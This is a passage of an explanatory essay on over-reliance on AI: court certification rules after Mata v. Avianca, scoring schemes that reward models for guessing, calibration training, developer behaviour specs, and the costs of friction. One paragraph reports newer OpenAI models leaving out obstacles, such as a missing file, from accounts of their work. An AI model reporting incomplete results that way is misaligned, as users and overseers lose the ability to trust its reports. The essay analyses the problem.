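Sariyar sees the danger in how easily people move from a draft that is good enough to send to a claim that needs evidence. Institutions can set rules that mark this transition. In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind it. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, went further by requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Irons and colleagues note that policies in law, research and healthcare now also make the user responsible for the accuracy of AI output.

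A lawyer can sign a certificate without checking the work. Peter LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata v. Avianca* without reading the cases it cited. A stricter rule would require evidence that only a check can produce, such as a copy of each decision downloaded from a court database. The source of the copy matters because the lawyers in that case responded to a demand for copies by submitting more text from ChatGPT.

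An office could put a column beside each figure in a report for its source and the name of the person who looked it up. Figures with an empty column could stay in a draft but not go to a client. The rule would add no work where Sariyar's shortcut is harmless, such as in an email declining an invitation. Elsewhere, each lookup would take time, and people would cut some true statements because they couldn't find a source. Charlotin's database can't show whether court rules of this kind work, because it contains no comparison of courts with and without them.

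### Why models guess, and how to train them not to

The remedies so far change what users do with an answer, but developers can also change the answer itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training and grading both encourage confident errors. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern. If the date appears only once in the training text, the model can't work it out from anything else, but it can easily produce a plausible one. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that scoring, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none.

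Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be to answer, and subtracting points for errors to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the probability of being right is greater than the threshold. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50 percent, three points at 75 percent and nine at 90 percent. The film-question experiments paid people by the 50 percent rule.

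The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI compared two small models from 2025 on a test of factual questions. o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. o4-mini scores two points higher under the usual grading, which counts only correct answers, but 47 points lower if each wrong answer subtracts a point.

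Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and its penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.24 for claiming 60 percent, which is the lowest possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) is one recent attempt to use rewards to train models to express their uncertainty faithfully.

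Another method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has a model answer the same question several times and trains it to hedge when its answers vary. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that this improved the match between hedging and uncertainty. Without such training, the match is poor. The same paper cites research in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94 percent, regardless of the explanations' quality. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that models' stated confidence doesn't reliably reflect their internal confidence.

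Honest wording is not enough to prevent over-reliance if the model's internal confidence is wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors recurred when it answered the same question again. A training method that uses consistency as a measure of confidence would teach such a model to sound sure of almost all its remaining errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes the same problem in its title.

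### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganized in October 2026, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a person's instructions are usually the clearest sign of what that person values. Earlier versions ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' grading, a confident error also scores lower than no answer.

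Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says that relying on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The constitution compares healthy trust in AI with trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is appropriate when the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it weren't. This is close to judging reliance by whether it is warranted, since the person's reasons count as well as the outcome.

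The two approaches could lead to different replies when a student asks for the answer to a fraction problem. If the model treats the request as the clearest sign of what the student wants, it should normally give the answer, although concern for the student's agency could count against that. If it goes by what the student would endorse on reflection, it has more reason to offer a hint. But it would then have to guess the student's aims, and a hint would irritate an adult who only wants to halve a recipe. Bastani and colleagues' guarded tutor did not have to guess because its instructions were to give hints.

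Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but only tests can show whether they comply. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Suppose a manager asks a model to add up a year's invoices, and the file for March is missing. If the model reports a total without mentioning March, the manager has no reason to doubt it. Hedged wording wouldn't help, because the sum of the other eleven months may be correct. A forcing question would help only if it led the manager to check the files behind the report, and they may have planned to read only the report. OpenAI says added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

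### Detecting over-reliance during use

If software could recognize over-reliance as it happens, it could interrupt only the people who need it. As a first step toward this, Liu and colleagues analyzed their logs of clicks, scrolling and pasting. They split the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. Of the 154 groups, 54 passed checks on data held back from the analysis, and 18 of those were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance.

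In a trip-planning task, people with high over-reliance pasted text five or six times a minute, compared with one to three times for people with low over-reliance. When ranking survival equipment, some people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot's page before placing each item, while others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

These are correlations, and they come from sessions where every participant received false information. In ordinary use, someone who pastes whole paragraphs may be copying correct text from a reliable model. Suppose 5 percent of sessions involve harmful over-reliance, and a detector flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 sessions, it would flag 4 correctly and 19 wrongly, so about one warning in six would be justified.

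Welzel and Vincent's writing program shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions, and leaves them to decide whether that matters. In a trial with four people, the display seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused. The trial was too small to show whether their writing changed, and similarity to a good suggestion isn't a fault. Communications of the ACM describes a more active method that Buçinca's group has tried. The system uses questions to estimate how much a person will rely on it, and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily.

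### Does friction drive people away?

The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that doctors and lawyers may tolerate interruptions, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that chatbots should demand this effort by showing users arguments between several models, including one that plays devil's advocate, and leaving users to settle the disagreement. The paper does not test this design.

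Riva's prediction is plausible, but experiments like these can't confirm it because they pay participants to stay. They do collect ratings, though. Bo and colleagues' participants rated the advice less helpful with any of the three changes, and less accurate with highlighting. Yet six of the 12 people whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed preferred the question about assumptions, and only one preferred no question. Some remedies don't interrupt people at all. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), telling writers what values an AI might hold was enough to make them rely on it less, although relying less isn't necessarily an improvement.

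The objection that friction merely replaces over-reliance with under-reliance has better support. On Bo and colleagues' law-school questions, people who saw highlighting accepted 18 fewer of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but also 14 fewer of every 100 pieces of right advice, so highlighting improves decisions only if the advice is right in fewer than 56 percent of disagreements. When the final answer was left out, people accepted 19 fewer pieces of wrong advice and 8 fewer pieces of right advice per 100, which raises the threshold to about 70 percent. These thresholds are rough, since the drops in accepted right advice weren't statistically significant. They are also on the high side, because a person who rejects wrong advice may still answer wrongly.

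A leading model is right far more often than that on many tasks, so adding friction to every answer would probably do more harm than good where all errors are equally serious. Adding it to selected answers could still help. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and its 10 lowest-confidence answers include 4 of the 5 errors. Only 6 of those 10 are right, which is low enough for leaving out the final answer to help. The user would be interrupted 10 times instead of 100 and could accept the other 90 answers, which contain one error. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the 10 selected answers would contain only half an error on average.
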